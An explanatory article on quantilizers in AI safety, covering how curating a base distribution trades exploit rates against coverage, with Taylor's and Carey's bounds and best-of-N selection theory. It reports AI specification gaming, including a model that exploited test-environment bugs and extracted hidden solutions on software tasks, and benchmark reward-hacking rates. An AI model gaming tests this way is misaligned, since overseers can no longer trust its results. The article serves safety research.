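# Capability and coverage costs of narrowing a base distribution to curated demonstrations

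## Quantilizers, base distributions and the reasons for narrowing them

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent that picks at random among its better options instead of always taking the one with the highest score. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, introduced it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The options come from a base distribution, which is a probability distribution over actions or answers that the system has usually learned from human behaviour. Choosing at random keeps the agent close to this base, so the agent also inherits any bad behaviour in it. One remedy is to narrow the base through curation, for instance by learning only from vetted experts or by deleting doubtful material from the training data. However, removing bad actions from the base often removes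 good ones as well.

### Proxies and exploits

Designers can seldom write down everything they want from a system, so they give it a proxy utility, U, which is a score that it can compute and that roughly tracks what they want. The discussion of *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, included an example from schools. An education authority wants children to be taught well, but it can measure test scores, so it pays teachers by those scores. Most of what raises scores is good teaching, but a teacher can also raise them by drilling old exam papers all year and dropping every topic the exam leaves out, or by correcting the answer sheets after the children have gone home. Actions like these, which score well on the proxy but which the designers would reject, are called exploits.

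Artificial agents find exploits too. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists a boat-racing program that circled one spot collecting a bonus and never finished the race, and simulated walkers that evolved long legs and gained their speed by falling over. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, under which a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes for the measure. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a form in which the proxy and the goal agree over the ordinary range but diverge at the extremes. Testing with weak optimization may then show no problem.

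### The procedure

Suppose the education authority uses a quantilizer to choose a lesson plan for next term. The base distribution is the set of plans that teachers write, each weighted by how often they use it. The quantilizer ranks the plans by proxy utility, here the predicted test score. It keeps the top fraction q, the quantile (the best-scoring tenth if q = 0.1), and draws one plan from it at random, in proportion to the base weights.

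Carey's formal definition assigns probability D(a)/q to every action a ranked above the cut-off, where D(a) is the probability of a in the base distribution. Actions below the cut-off get zero, and the action that straddles it gets the remaining probability.

At q = 1, the quantilizer discards nothing and imitates the base. As q approaches 0, it picks the action with the highest proxy utility in the base's support, which is the set of actions that have any probability in the base. Even the strictest quantilizer can therefore only choose actions within the support, whereas an ordinary maximizer can choose one that no teacher has ever taken.

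### Taylor's guarantee

The definition puts a cap on every action: none can become more than 1/q times as probable as it was in the base. This factor is the amplification. Now let c(a) be the cost of action a, meaning the harm that the proxy leaves out, and assume it is never negative. Writing Q(a) for the quantilizer's probabilities, the average cost under the quantilizer is

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) × the average cost under the base.

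*New paper*, MIRI's summary of Taylor's work, gives the usual figures: a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times.

The same inequality bounds how often a quantilizer chooses an exploit. If each exploit has a cost of one and every other action a cost of zero, the average cost under the base is the exploit rate ε, the probability that one draw from the base is an exploit. The quantilizer's chance of choosing an exploit is then at most ε/q. If two of a hundred equally likely lesson plans are exploits, ε is 0.02. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps ten plans, and if both exploits are among them, the chance of drawing one is 2 in 10, which equals the bound. With q = 0.02 it keeps only two plans, and both may be exploits. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about the worst case, in which all of the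 proxy's error is in the fraction that the quantilizer keeps. This case is plausible because a high score is part of what makes an action an exploit.

Quantilizers are attractive because designers don't have to identify the bad actions. They only need to be confident that the base distribution seldom produces them. *Another view of quantilizers* treats the proxy as an estimate of the true utility, with an error that is small on average across the base distribution but may be large for any particular action. A maximizer picks the single action with the highest estimate, which may be one where the estimate is badly wrong.

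Taylor also proved that no other policy achieves higher expected proxy utility under the same cap. If no action's probability may exceed D(a)/q, an agent maximizes proxy utility by starting at the top of the ranking and giving each action its maximum probability until the total reaches one, which is quantilizing. Carey restates the companion result that the possible loss is unbounded for an agent that puts any probability on an action outside the base distribution's support, because good behaviour in the base is no evidence about actions that never occur there.

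The guarantee depends on conditions that affect what curation can achieve. It assumes that the hidden part of an action's value is a cost. But some lesson plans may do a great deal of good that no test measures, and these can offset some very harmful plans in the base distribution's average. A quantilizer may then discard the beneficial plans and keep the harmful ones. Carey shows that if hidden value can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. An agent that quantilizes three successive choices at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to 1,000 times as probable as it was in the base. A comment on *Explained simply*, an introductory LessWrong post, warns of this problem for an agent that quantilizes each day of stock trading separately, and MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers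 do badly.

Carey's version of the theorem also shows the tradeoff in choosing q. Suppose hidden value is never positive and averages at least −k under the base distribution. The quantilizer's true performance is then at least its expected proxy utility minus k/q. Lowering q raises the proxy utility but also raises the penalty k/q, which grows quickly as q gets small. Curation is an attempt to lower k, or ε, instead.

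### Where a base comes from

The most direct source of a base distribution is recorded human action. A designer collects demonstrations and trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation, a method called behavioural cloning. Carey built quantilizers this way for three simulated tasks, ranking the demonstrations by proxy reward and cloning only the top fraction. Cloning can be accurate enough to reproduce even the expert's shortcuts. Simchowitz and Tedrake prove that, given a strong enough generative model and low-level controllers that keep the system stable, it can match the distribution of essentially arbitrary expert behaviour at each time step.

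A second source for the base distribution is a generative model trained on a large amount of human text. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests giving such a model the task and asking for the plan of a good person who wants to accomplish it. Each reply is one draw from the base distribution. The post notes that the model may instead produce the plan of someone who only thinks he is good. Asking for the plan of an "extremely capable" person produces better plans but also more dangerous ones, so changing the prompt shifts the base distribution before any selection begins.

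Given a model, the selection is simple to program. One comment on *Explained simply* describes sampling many outputs, scoring them with a reward model to estimate where the chosen percentile lies, then sampling until an output scores above it. Best-of-N is a substitute that takes less compute. It draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest proxy score. An action can be returned only if it is among the N draws, which has probability at most N × D(a), so best-of-N multiplies an action's probability by at most N. Best-of-10 therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but its pick ranks slightly lower on average. When no two scores tie, that pick is about 9% from the top of the ranking on average, against 5% for the quantilizer.

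Neither method can find what the base hardly ever produces. Coverage is the probability that the base gives to the good actions for a task, and it can be low even when those actions are in the support. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku, but not in the way a human does. A base that imitates human solvers will usually fill in the grid wrongly, so a quantilizer using that base is unlikely to solve the puzzle, although the AI could have solved it without imitating humans. Repeated draws give limited help. If one draw in a thousand is correct, pass@N, the probability that at least one of N draws is correct, is about 10% for a hundred draws, and something must still recognise the correct one.

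### When the base itself contains exploits

Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their error. In the discussion of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, one commenter expects the statistical trade-off between safety and selection to matter less than a training distribution that was unsafe from the start. Recent measurements give that worry some support. METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI models, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate on software tasks than any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to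 over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often a range of mostly older models used exploits on tasks involving tools. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9% of cases, GPT-4o in 0.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Although these are finished models rather than imitators of people, a designer who sampled from one would be using it as a base. At DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate (ε = 0.139), Taylor's bound for q = 0.1 exceeds 100%, so it gives no protection. At GPT-4o's rate (ε = 0.009), the bound is 9% for q = 0.1 and 90% for q = 0.01. A measured rate of zero doesn't rule out exploits, since 300 trials without one are still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

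For a given model, ε can vary with the task. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' performance on tests they could see with their performance on held-out tests of the same features working together. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. A base distribution that looks clean on short exercises may be much less clean on the long tasks people want help with.

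### Ways to curate, and what they cost

A designer can choose the demonstrators before collecting any data. For example, an authority might record only teachers whose pupils still do well years later. The system would then learn those teachers' habits, though good teachers may also know the tricks of the exam better than anyone.

A designer can narrow the base distribution after recording demonstrations from everybody, by deleting the examples that a reviewer or an automatic filter flags. A model trained on the remaining examples generalises from them, so it may still assign some probability to an exploit. Deletion also removes whatever else the model could have learned from the flagged examples.

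The designer can also leave the model unchanged, check each output and reject the bad ones. This makes the remaining outputs more probable, including any exploit the checker missed. If ε is 2%, and a checker catches nine in ten exploits but rejects half of all outputs, the new exploit rate is 0.4%, not 0.2%. A quantilizer also rejects most of its draws, but it ranks them by the proxy, on which exploits score well by definition. Curation therefore needs judgment that does not rely on the proxy, which usually takes people's time.

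Narrowing the base distribution lowers the exploit rate, but it can also reduce performance and leave gaps on unfamiliar tasks. Careful vetting may discard unusual actions that were among the best available, along with the exploits they resembled. Experts who work only on standard cases leave few examples of how to handle unusual ones, so a narrow base may have poor coverage there, or no support at all.

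Third, narrowing the base can require stricter selection, which directly affects the guarantee. Suppose a task needs an action whose proxy score reaches a target t. The good-enough mass g is the probability that one draw from the base is a legitimate action that reaches t. If curation lowers g, an operator who still needs to reach t has to use a smaller q, which further amplifies every exploit that survived the vetting. Halving ε does not improve Taylor's bound if q has to be halved as well.

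## When stricter selection cancels a lower exploit rate

The quantile q is a free choice in Taylor's bound of ε/q, but in practice it depends largely on the task. An education authority that wants a usable lesson plan has to select strictly enough to exclude most inadequate plans. How strict the selection must be depends on how common good plans are in the base distribution, and curation changes both that frequency and the exploit rate.

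### The break-even condition

For a single decision, the actions in the base distribution fall into three groups. Exploits have total probability ε, legitimate actions that reach the target t have total probability g, and all other actions fall short of the target. We assume that every exploit scores above the target, which is unfavourable to the quantilizer.

The actions that reach the target then make up a fraction g + ε of the base. An operator who wants only such actions sets q = g + ε. The quantilizer keeps exactly this group and draws from it in proportion to the base weights, so

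chance of an exploit = ε/(g + ε),

and the number of exploits per legitimate success is ε/g. Since q = g + ε, the chance of an exploit equals Taylor's bound.

Some designs fix a target score and let it determine q. Benjamin Kolb's project proposal, *Scalable Soft Optimization*, has the operator choose a score threshold and then sample from the base distribution conditional on meeting it. For a given base distribution, each threshold corresponds to one value of q. The operator may not notice that q has shrunk, because the threshold is the same as before.

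If q is larger than g + ε, the quantilizer also keeps some actions that miss the target. The chance of an exploit falls to ε/q and the chance of a legitimate success falls to g/q, so their ratio is still ε/g. If q is smaller than g + ε, the quantilizer discards some actions that meet the target. When exploits have the highest scores, it discards legitimate actions first, and at q = ε only exploits remain. Stricter selection helps at this point only if legitimate actions happen to outscore exploits.

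Now write ε′ and g′ for the curated base. Curation lowers the number of exploits per success when ε′/g′ < ε/g, which is the same as

ε/ε′ > g/g′.

Curation makes a usable answer less likely to be an exploit only if it cuts the exploit rate ε by a larger factor than it cuts the good-enough mass g. If both fall fivefold, each usable answer is as likely to be an exploit as before, and the operator needs five times as many draws to get a usable answer. If curation raises g, any cut in ε is a gain.

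Some exploits are clumsy and miss the target, so ε should count only those that reach it. Reviewers probably find the clumsy ones most easily, but deleting them makes the base look cleaner without changing the selected answers.

### What a filter has to get right

The condition becomes simpler when curation only deletes actions. Suppose a filter keeps a share r of the exploits and a share s of the good-enough actions. The probabilities that survive add up to some total Z below one, so renormalizing divides each of them by Z:

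ε′ = rε/Z and g′ = sg/Z, so ε′/g′ = (r/s) × (ε/g).

The filter helps if it keeps a smaller share of exploits than of good-enough actions, and r/s measures by how much. Because Z cancels, what the filter does to mediocre actions doesn't affect this ratio. Deleting many of them lets the operator select the same group as before with a larger q, so the larger q doesn't make the selection safer, even though it looks that way.

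The exploit rate can therefore fall while exploits become a larger share of the actions that reach the target. The checker described earlier caught nine in ten exploits, rejected half of all outputs and cut ε from 2% to 0.4%. Suppose g was 8%, and the checker tends to reject anything unusual, so it passes only one in twenty of the good-enough actions. Then g falls to 0.8%, and exploits rise from one in five of the actions that reach the target to one in three.

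The same arithmetic applies to choosing demonstrators if everyone's actions are already recorded. Here r is the chosen people's share of all recorded exploits, and s is their share of the good-enough actions. A panel of teachers who wrote 30% of the good-enough plans and 5% of the exploits is a filter with r/s = 1/6. The calculation is less exact when the designer trains a new model on the filtered actions, because the model generalises and may restore some of what the filter removed, good or bad. In that case, ε′ and g′ must be measured again.

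### An invented example

The following figures are invented. An education authority has a broad base of plans from all its teachers and a curated base of plans from a vetted panel. The panel's exploit rate is a fifth of the rate for all teachers. The authority has two planning tasks. The first is to plan a term for an ordinary class, which the panel does every year. The second is to plan a term for a class in which most pupils have just arrived from abroad, which hardly anyone on the panel has done. To keep the comparison simple, the broad base has the same ε and g on both tasks.

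| Base and task | ε | g | q | Chance of an exploit | Chance of a legitimate success | Legitimate successes per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, either task | 0.1% | 4.9% | 5% | 2% | 98% | 49 |
| Curated, familiar task | 0.02% | 19.98% | 20% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 999 |
| Curated, novel task | 0.02% | 0.48% | 0.5% | 4% | 96% | 24 |
| Curated, novel task, q held at 5% | 0.02% | 0.48% | 5% | 0.4% | 9.6% | 24 |

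On the familiar task, curation makes exploits rarer and good plans more common, so the authority can select less strictly, and the chance of an exploit falls from 2% to 0.1%. On the novel task, curation cuts the exploit rate fivefold but also cuts the good-enough mass, g, about tenfold. The authority therefore has to keep the top 0.5% instead of the top 5%, and the chance of an exploit doubles. If g were 0.98% on the novel task, the chance of an exploit would be the same with or without curation.

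An authority could hold q at 5% instead of selecting more strictly. The chance of an exploit then falls to 0.4%, well below the broad base's 2%, but performance suffers because only 9.6% of draws are legitimate successes and 90% miss the target. The safety gain is lost once someone rejects the plans that miss and draws again. Repeating until a plan reaches the target is the same as selecting at q = 0.5%, and 4% of the plans that pass are exploits.

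Accepting the misses doesn't justify using the curated base either. Let a legitimate success be worth 1, a miss 0 and an exploit −L. Each draw is worth (g − εL)/q, for any q of at least g + ε. On the novel task, this is positive for the curated base only if L is below 24, and for the broad base only if L is below 49. At L = 10 and q = 5%, a draw from the broad base is worth 0.78 and one from the curated base 0.056. Once L exceeds 49, neither base is worth using and the authority should give the task to a person. The curated base is therefore not the best choice on this task at any value of L. The only reason to use it there would be doubt about the broad base's exploit rate, for instance if nobody has checked it.

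The curated base can still be worth using overall. If the authority uses it for everything, at the strictness each task needs, the average chance of an exploit stays below 2% as long as fewer than about 49% of tasks are novel. The authority does even better by using the panel for familiar tasks and the broad base for novel ones, provided it can tell them apart.

Checking the condition requires estimating small probabilities, which takes many samples. Even 15,000 draws from the base without one exploit would only just support a claim that ε is below 0.02%. Auditing the selected answers requires fewer checks, because exploits are more common among them. By the usual standards of statistical testing, distinguishing a 2% rate from a 4% rate takes roughly 1,100 audited answers from each base. The audit has to cover unfamiliar tasks separately, or good results on familiar tasks will hide poor results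 on unfamiliar ones.

### When no legitimate action reaches the target

If g = 0, no value of q produces a legitimate success. If the base also contains no exploits, the quantilizer misses the target however strict it is, which is a harmless failure. If the base contains even a trace of exploits, any action that reaches the target is an exploit, since ε/(g + ε) = 100%. An operator who keeps lowering q will eventually see the score reach the target, but can't tell from the score that the result is an exploit.

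MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer that could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose such a plan if its base distribution gives the plan a very low probability. But if the operator demands a larger fall in cancer deaths than any ordinary research plan can deliver, the harmful plan may be the only one that meets the cutoff.

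The Sudoku example in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* is close to this situation. The agent maximizes its score minus a penalty for departing from the base, and for one form of the penalty the best policy is a quantilizer, with the penalty's weight corresponding to q. Since the imitation base rarely completes the grid, the agent solves the puzzle only if the weight is very low. If one imitation in a million is correct, the agent has to multiply some probabilities by a million to return it. This is harmless in Sudoku, where anyone can check the answer, but the same factor would be alarming in a task where an exploit can pass for a solution.

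### The same result in Carey's terms

Counting exploits treats them all as equally bad. Carey instead works with amounts of harm. He defines the true value of an action as U(a) + I(a), where I is the implicit reward, the part the designers never wrote down. He calls demonstrations k-adequate if I averages at least −k over them. The idea is that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions has to show it in the demonstrations.

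When implicit reward is never positive, the penalty in Carey's guarantee is k/q. At the same expected proxy utility, curation improves the guarantee only if it lowers k by a larger factor than it lowers q. If each exploit has an implicit reward of −1 and everything else has an implicit reward of 0, k equals ε and the penalties in the example equal the chances of an exploit: 0.02 for the broad base, 0.001 for the curated base on the familiar task and 0.04 for the curated base on the novel task.

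A filter can also cut the exploit rate ε sharply while barely reducing k. Suppose exploits make up 0.1% of a base distribution. Nine in ten are petty, with a harm of 1, and one in ten is grave, with a harm of 1,000. Then k is about 0.101, and almost all of it comes from the grave exploits. A filter that deletes every petty exploit cuts ε tenfold but k by less than 1%. If the filter also forces the operator to halve q, the guarantee gets nearly twice as bad.

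Carey's theorem also covers actions with hidden benefits, as long as none exceeds some limit c. Writing Q for the quantilizer's distribution, D(a) is at least q × Q(a) for every action, and I(a) − c is never positive, so

−k ≤ Σ D(a)·(I(a) − c) + c ≤ q·Σ Q(a)·(I(a) − c) + c.

Rearranging gives a lower bound of −k/q − c(1 − q)/q on average implicit reward under the quantilizer. The second term, which accounts for offsetting benefits that selection may discard, lowers the bound by 19c at q = 5% and by 199c at q = 0.5%. Vetting people for good conduct does not lower c, so strict selection on a narrow base is especially risky where ordinary actions can have large unmeasured benefits. MIRI similarly remarks that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions in the base tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

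An operator whose narrow base has no good-enough action might let the system search outside it. Carey's result that such strategies have no lower bound applies here. Suppose an action with zero probability in the base has a hidden loss of any size. That loss doesn't change the base's average implicit reward, so the demonstrations are as adequate as before, but a strategy with any chance of taking the action can lose an unlimited amount. Curation can create this risk by removing actions that the broad base covered. If the broad base gave an action a small probability, its adequacy put some limit on the harm the action could do. Deleting the action removes that limit, so nothing bounds the harm if an agent rediscovers the action through its own search.

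Mixing imitation with optimization doesn't avoid the problem. As the number of actions approaches a continuum, each action's probability in the base distribution approaches zero. Carey points out that an algorithm that picks the one action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to the demonstrations then has no lower bound either.

Carey finds that quantilizing is the wrong choice under some conditions. Suppose hidden benefits may be unlimited but no action does more than h of hidden harm. A maximizer then guarantees the highest available proxy utility minus h, and an imitator guarantees the base's average proxy utility minus k. No strategy can guarantee more than the larger of these two amounts, so the operator should either maximize or imitate.

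Curation looks better for an imitator than for a quantilizer, because at q = 1 the remaining exploits are not amplified and the guarantee tightens by the full reduction in k. But an imitator of the curated base would succeed legitimately in only 0.48% of attempts at the novel task. Curation followed by plain imitation therefore makes sense where most of what the vetted people do is already good enough. The gain in proxy utility from quantilizing outweighs the rise in k/q only where actions much better than average are still fairly common.

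### Tasks with many steps

When an agent selects separately at each of T steps, the cap on amplification becomes (1/q)^T. Keeping the better half of the options at each of ten steps can make a sequence 1,024 times as probable as in the base. To hold total amplification at 20, the figure for a single choice at q = 5%, the agent has to keep the top 74% at each of ten steps, or the top 97% at each of a hundred. If curation makes good actions rarer at every step, the agent has little room to compensate by selecting more strictly.

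Selecting whole sequences avoids this compounding. Kolb proposes sampling complete runs conditional on their total score reaching the threshold. An agent can do this one step at a time by weighting each action's base probability by the chance that the base, continuing from there, would reach the threshold. Over a whole run the intermediate chances cancel, so each successful run has its base probability divided by q, the base's overall chance of success. The amplification is therefore 1/q, regardless of the number of steps. Kolb notes that this works cleanly only if the environment is deterministic. If luck also affects the outcome, the policy may take too many risks or too few.

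*Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (2025) identifies a further flaw in policies of this kind. At each step the policy favours actions that would lead to success if the base made all later choices, but the policy itself will make them. More accurate prediction doesn't remove this flaw. It probably favours exploits, because the base seldom completes a plan that takes twenty careful steps, so the policy gives the first step little weight. A shortcut that takes one odd action and then finishes by itself doesn't lose weight in this way.

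Whether curation reduces exploits per legitimate success over many steps depends on the kind of exploit. Suppose a task takes twenty steps, and curation cuts the exploit rate at each step to a fifth and the chance of a good action at each step by a tenth. If an exploit replaces only one step and the agent still has to do the other nineteen, exploits per legitimate success fall by a factor of 4.5. But if a single exploit at the first step replaces the entire task, as when an agent edits the test instead of writing the program, a legitimate success still needs all twenty steps. Its probability falls to 0.9 to the power 20, or 12% of what it was, so exploits per legitimate success rise by about 60%.

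Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, proposed another way to limit compounding in two 2018 posts listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page. She adapted quantilizers to decision problems with many steps by capping how often the agent visits any state of the world, relative to a reference policy, instead of capping each choice. This requires the hidden harm to be a sum of penalties attached to individual states. Harm that depends on the order of events, for example, fits only if each state's description includes the history.

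Selection can also compound over repeated retraining. A reply to *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a model on its own outputs so that its expected scores gradually rise. The operator could then ask for merely good research and get better research each time. Adam Jermyn, who wrote the post, was not much reassured, because a gradual path may still lead from an ordinary human to a dangerous model. The arithmetic supports his concern, since retraining on the better half of the outputs can double an exploit's rate each round, and so multiply it by 1,024 over ten rounds, unless somebody checks the base again between rounds.

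### Arguments about whether the price is worth paying

Kosoy has defended the restriction to human actions as a limitation worth accepting for safety. In the design she was discussing, the base is the user's own policy and the proxy is the user's estimate of success. The danger is that the AI's actions corrupt that estimate. If the user's own policy leads to corruption with probability ε, and the AI keeps a fraction φ of that policy, its chance of corruption is at most ε/φ. This is Taylor's bound in different notation. A reader asked whether φ should be more than twice ε, and she answered that it should probably be much more than that.

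In the example, φ is 50 times ε with the broad base. To keep the same margin with the curated base on the novel task, the authority would set φ at 1%, and only 48% of draws would be legitimate successes. It would lose half its performance to stay at the 2% risk it had before curation. So restricting the base to human actions may well be worth the lost performance, while restricting it further to vetted humans sacrifices more performance and has no benefit on this task.

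Kosoy added that the support matters less than it seems, because a sequence of actions can be possible in the base but so improbable that a quantilizer will never follow it. Her design maximizes expected utility under a safety constraint, and she called quantilization only an existence proof that some policy satisfies that constraint. A better policy may exist if, for example, the AI can assume that the user is roughly rational. The break-even condition therefore holds for quantilizers but not for every agent that learns from people. But a better policy has to use information beyond the base and the proxy, and the argument doesn't yet include any.

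Jermyn is more pessimistic about selection itself, arguing that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying generative model to the extent that it is more powerful. A single sample from a model of good people is unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the base distribution. Taking the best of many samples makes both more likely. The model may then imitate a biologist more capable than anyone alive, or a deceptive AI posing as such a biologist.

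For a fixed base, the formulas support his argument almost exactly. As q falls from 1 to g + ε, the chance of success and the chance of an exploit both grow by the factor 1/q. Below that point, only the chance of an exploit can grow. Curation is the one change that can alter the ratio between them, so his argument is a reason to work on the base rather than the selection. The argument matters more on unfamiliar tasks, where strict selection reaches the outputs that vetted demonstrations tell us least about.

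Jermyn also objects to the amount of computation required. Finding an answer in the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples but provides only log₂(1/q) bits of selection. In the example, the curated base needs about 5 samples on the familiar task and 200 on the novel one, which provide 2.3 and 7.6 bits. He suspects that the computation would be better used to train larger models for longer.

Jermyn allows for one possible exception, which Taylor called targeted impact. The designer requires low impact only within a restricted domain, leaving the quantilizer free to have a large effect elsewhere. According to MIRI's summary, this may bring the benefits of maximization without proportional harm. Jermyn could not see how it differed from ordinary quantilizing. It would at least require the designer to know in advance where the harm might occur.

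Prompting is also a form of selection. Ryan Carey (2021) observed in *RyanCarey's Shortform* that a language model can count as a quantilizer of human text, with q equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. That probability is tiny, so the guarantee is very weak. If a prompt has a probability of one in a thousand and the operator then keeps the top 5% of answers, the amplification relative to raw human text can reach a factor of 20,000. The practical solution is to treat the prompted model as the base and measure ε on its answers, because vetting the training text alone doesn't establish the exploit rate for an unusual prompt.

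The commenter who worried more about an unsafe base than about this trade-off also told Jermyn that quantilizers are meant to be safer than non-generative systems when the base is safe and the task needs little filtering. The emphasis on the base fits the formulas, since ε/g depends on the base and not on q. But curation can make the base safer while making stricter filtering necessary. In the example, the novel task has a worse outcome despite its safer base. The commenter's reply holds for tasks that vetted people do often.

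To save computation, the commenter also suggested training a student model on the filtered answers, so that the operator would generate the 200 samples during training instead of at every use. However, a student that faithfully copies the selected answers also copies the exploits among them, so it would start with an exploit rate of about 4% on the novel task.

Another reply to Jermyn held that the guarantee disappears unless each action's hidden cost has an upper limit, and he doubted that useful limits exist. Carey's theorem instead requires a limit on hidden benefits and a finite average hidden cost in the base. But without an upper limit on cost, that average is hard to estimate. If one action in a million has a hidden cost of ten million units, it adds 10 to k, and a sample of a few thousand demonstrations will almost certainly miss it. Vetting the demonstrators may lower this risk,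 but the sample can't be used to tell whether it has.

Another objection is that there may be nothing to select from. A very accurate predictor of one person would assign nearly all its probability to what that person will do, and the probability left for other actions would reflect the quirks of the learning algorithm more than the person. Selection is unnecessary if the predicted action reaches the target; otherwise, the quantilizer is choosing among the predictor's errors, which nobody has vouched for.

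One proposed answer is to vary the circumstances. People often pick a plan because they happened to think of it rather than because they rejected the others, so a designer could ask what the person would do if the options came in another order or a random word had just crossed their mind. This probably works in many cases, but some variations distort the decision. For example, changing the temperature of the room is a bad way to explore whether someone should wear a jacket.

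Including many people is a simpler source of variety. If each of 1,000 teachers always writes the same plan for the new class, and 49 of those plans are good enough while one is an exploit, the pool matches the broad base, with g = 4.9% and ε = 0.1%. If the authority then vets the teachers and keeps 50, none of whom writes a good enough plan, g is zero, and drawing again only returns the same 50 plans.

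## What coverage theory proves about selecting from a narrow base

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how well any selection rule can do, and so on how far a cleverer rule can make up for the good actions a narrow base lacks. The rule may draw answers from the base, look up how probable each one was, and score it with a reward model, a trained network that estimates an answer's quality and so serves as the proxy utility. The limit depends on how well the base covers the behaviour the operator wants and on how large the reward model's errors are.

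### The coverage coefficient

Let π be the desired policy, meaning the distribution over answers that the operator would like the system to have, and let D be the base. The coverage coefficient is

C = Σ π(a) × π(a)/D(a).

C is the average, over answers drawn from the desired policy, of each answer's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the base. If the desired policy is the base itself, C is 1. If the operator wants one particular answer and the base gives it a probability of 1/20, C is 20. If curation cuts that probability to 1/200, C rises to 200, and if the base never gives the answer, C is infinite.

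Usually several legitimate answers reach the target. Suppose the desired policy draws from all of them in proportion to their base weights. Each is then 1/g times as probable as in the base, so C = 1/g. For the education authority's novel task, C is about 20 with the broad base and about 208 with the curated one.

### A limit on every selection rule

Let m be the reward model's mean squared error on the base, which is the average squared difference between score and true value over answers drawn from the base. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection rule, and any C of at least 16 that the base allows, there is some problem on which the rule falls short of the desired policy by at least

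¼ × √(C × m).

More computation does not help. If scores run from 0 to 1 and m is 0.0025 (a typical error of 0.05), the loss on such a problem is at least about 0.06 at C = 20 and 0.18 at C = 200.

The mean squared error m is an average over the base, so a reward model can be badly wrong about a rare answer and still have a small m. In an invented example, two answers each have a probability of 1/200 in the base, and the reward model scores both at 0.5, although one is worth 1 and the other 0. The reward model is exact everywhere else, and no other answer is worth more than 0.5. Then m is (1/200 + 1/200) × 0.25 = 0.0025. No selection rule can tell the two answers apart, so none can average more than 0.5, while the desired policy gets 1. If each answer had a probability of 1/20, the same m would allow true values no further apart than about 0.66 and 0.34, and a loss of about 0.16.

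The theorem describes the worst case, so results on a given task may be much better. Huang and colleagues also note that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's errors, which would make their bounds conservative.

### Why best-of-N improves and then degrades

For best-of-N, with true values between 0 and 1, they show that the loss is at most about

C/N + √(N × m),

leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. The first term reflects the risk that none of the N candidates is as good as what the desired policy would produce, and it shrinks as N grows. The second grows, because a larger N brings in more of the rare answers that the reward model overrates. Accuracy therefore tends to rise with N and then fall, and the turning point can differ from prompt to prompt, so the operator may not know where it is.

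Even with the best N, best-of-N can miss the theoretical limit. On some problems its loss shrinks only with the cube root of m, while the limit shrinks with the square root, so an eightfold cut in the reward model's typical error would cut the loss fourfold instead of eightfold. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal when the desired policy raises the probability of all its answers by the same factor, as it does when C = 1/g. But N has to grow in proportion to C, so the authority would need about ten times as many candidates on the novel task with the curated base.

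Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm in which the amount of sampling and the strictness of selection are set separately. It draws N answers and uses their scores to set a cut-off λ. An answer with score U gets the weight (U − λ)/β if U is above λ and zero otherwise, where the operator chooses β and the algorithm sets λ so that the weights average one. The algorithm then accepts answers with probability proportional to their weights and returns the first one accepted. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every answer above its cut-off by the same factor, whereas here the factor increases with the score. If scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and β is 0.005, the cut-off is 0.9 and the largest factor is 20.

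That largest factor stays near 20 however many answers the algorithm draws. In best-of-N, by contrast, going from 20 candidates to 8,192 raises the cap on amplification from 20 to 8,192. The algorithm is called pessimistic because it discounts high scores on rare answers. It maximizes the expected score minus β(C − 1)/2, where C is the coverage coefficient of the resulting policy, so the penalty grows as the policy shifts toward answers the base seldom gives. With the right β, its loss matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor, but the right β depends on C and m, and the operator may not know either.

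They tested both methods on about 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with about 20,000 sampled answers to each. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy at N = 8,192, relative to a single draw from the base model, for the smallest and largest of their four reward models.

| Base model | Smallest reward model, best-of-N | Smallest reward model, pessimistic | Largest reward model, best-of-N | Largest reward model, pessimistic |
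|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-N did worse than not selecting at all, while the pessimistic algorithm avoided that loss but gained little. With the largest, best-of-N beat the pessimistic algorithm, by a wide margin on Mistral-7B. On one problem the authors examined closely, the largest reward model gave its highest score to a right answer, so best-of-N would always pick a right answer if N were large enough, and the pessimistic algorithm's caution could only hurt.

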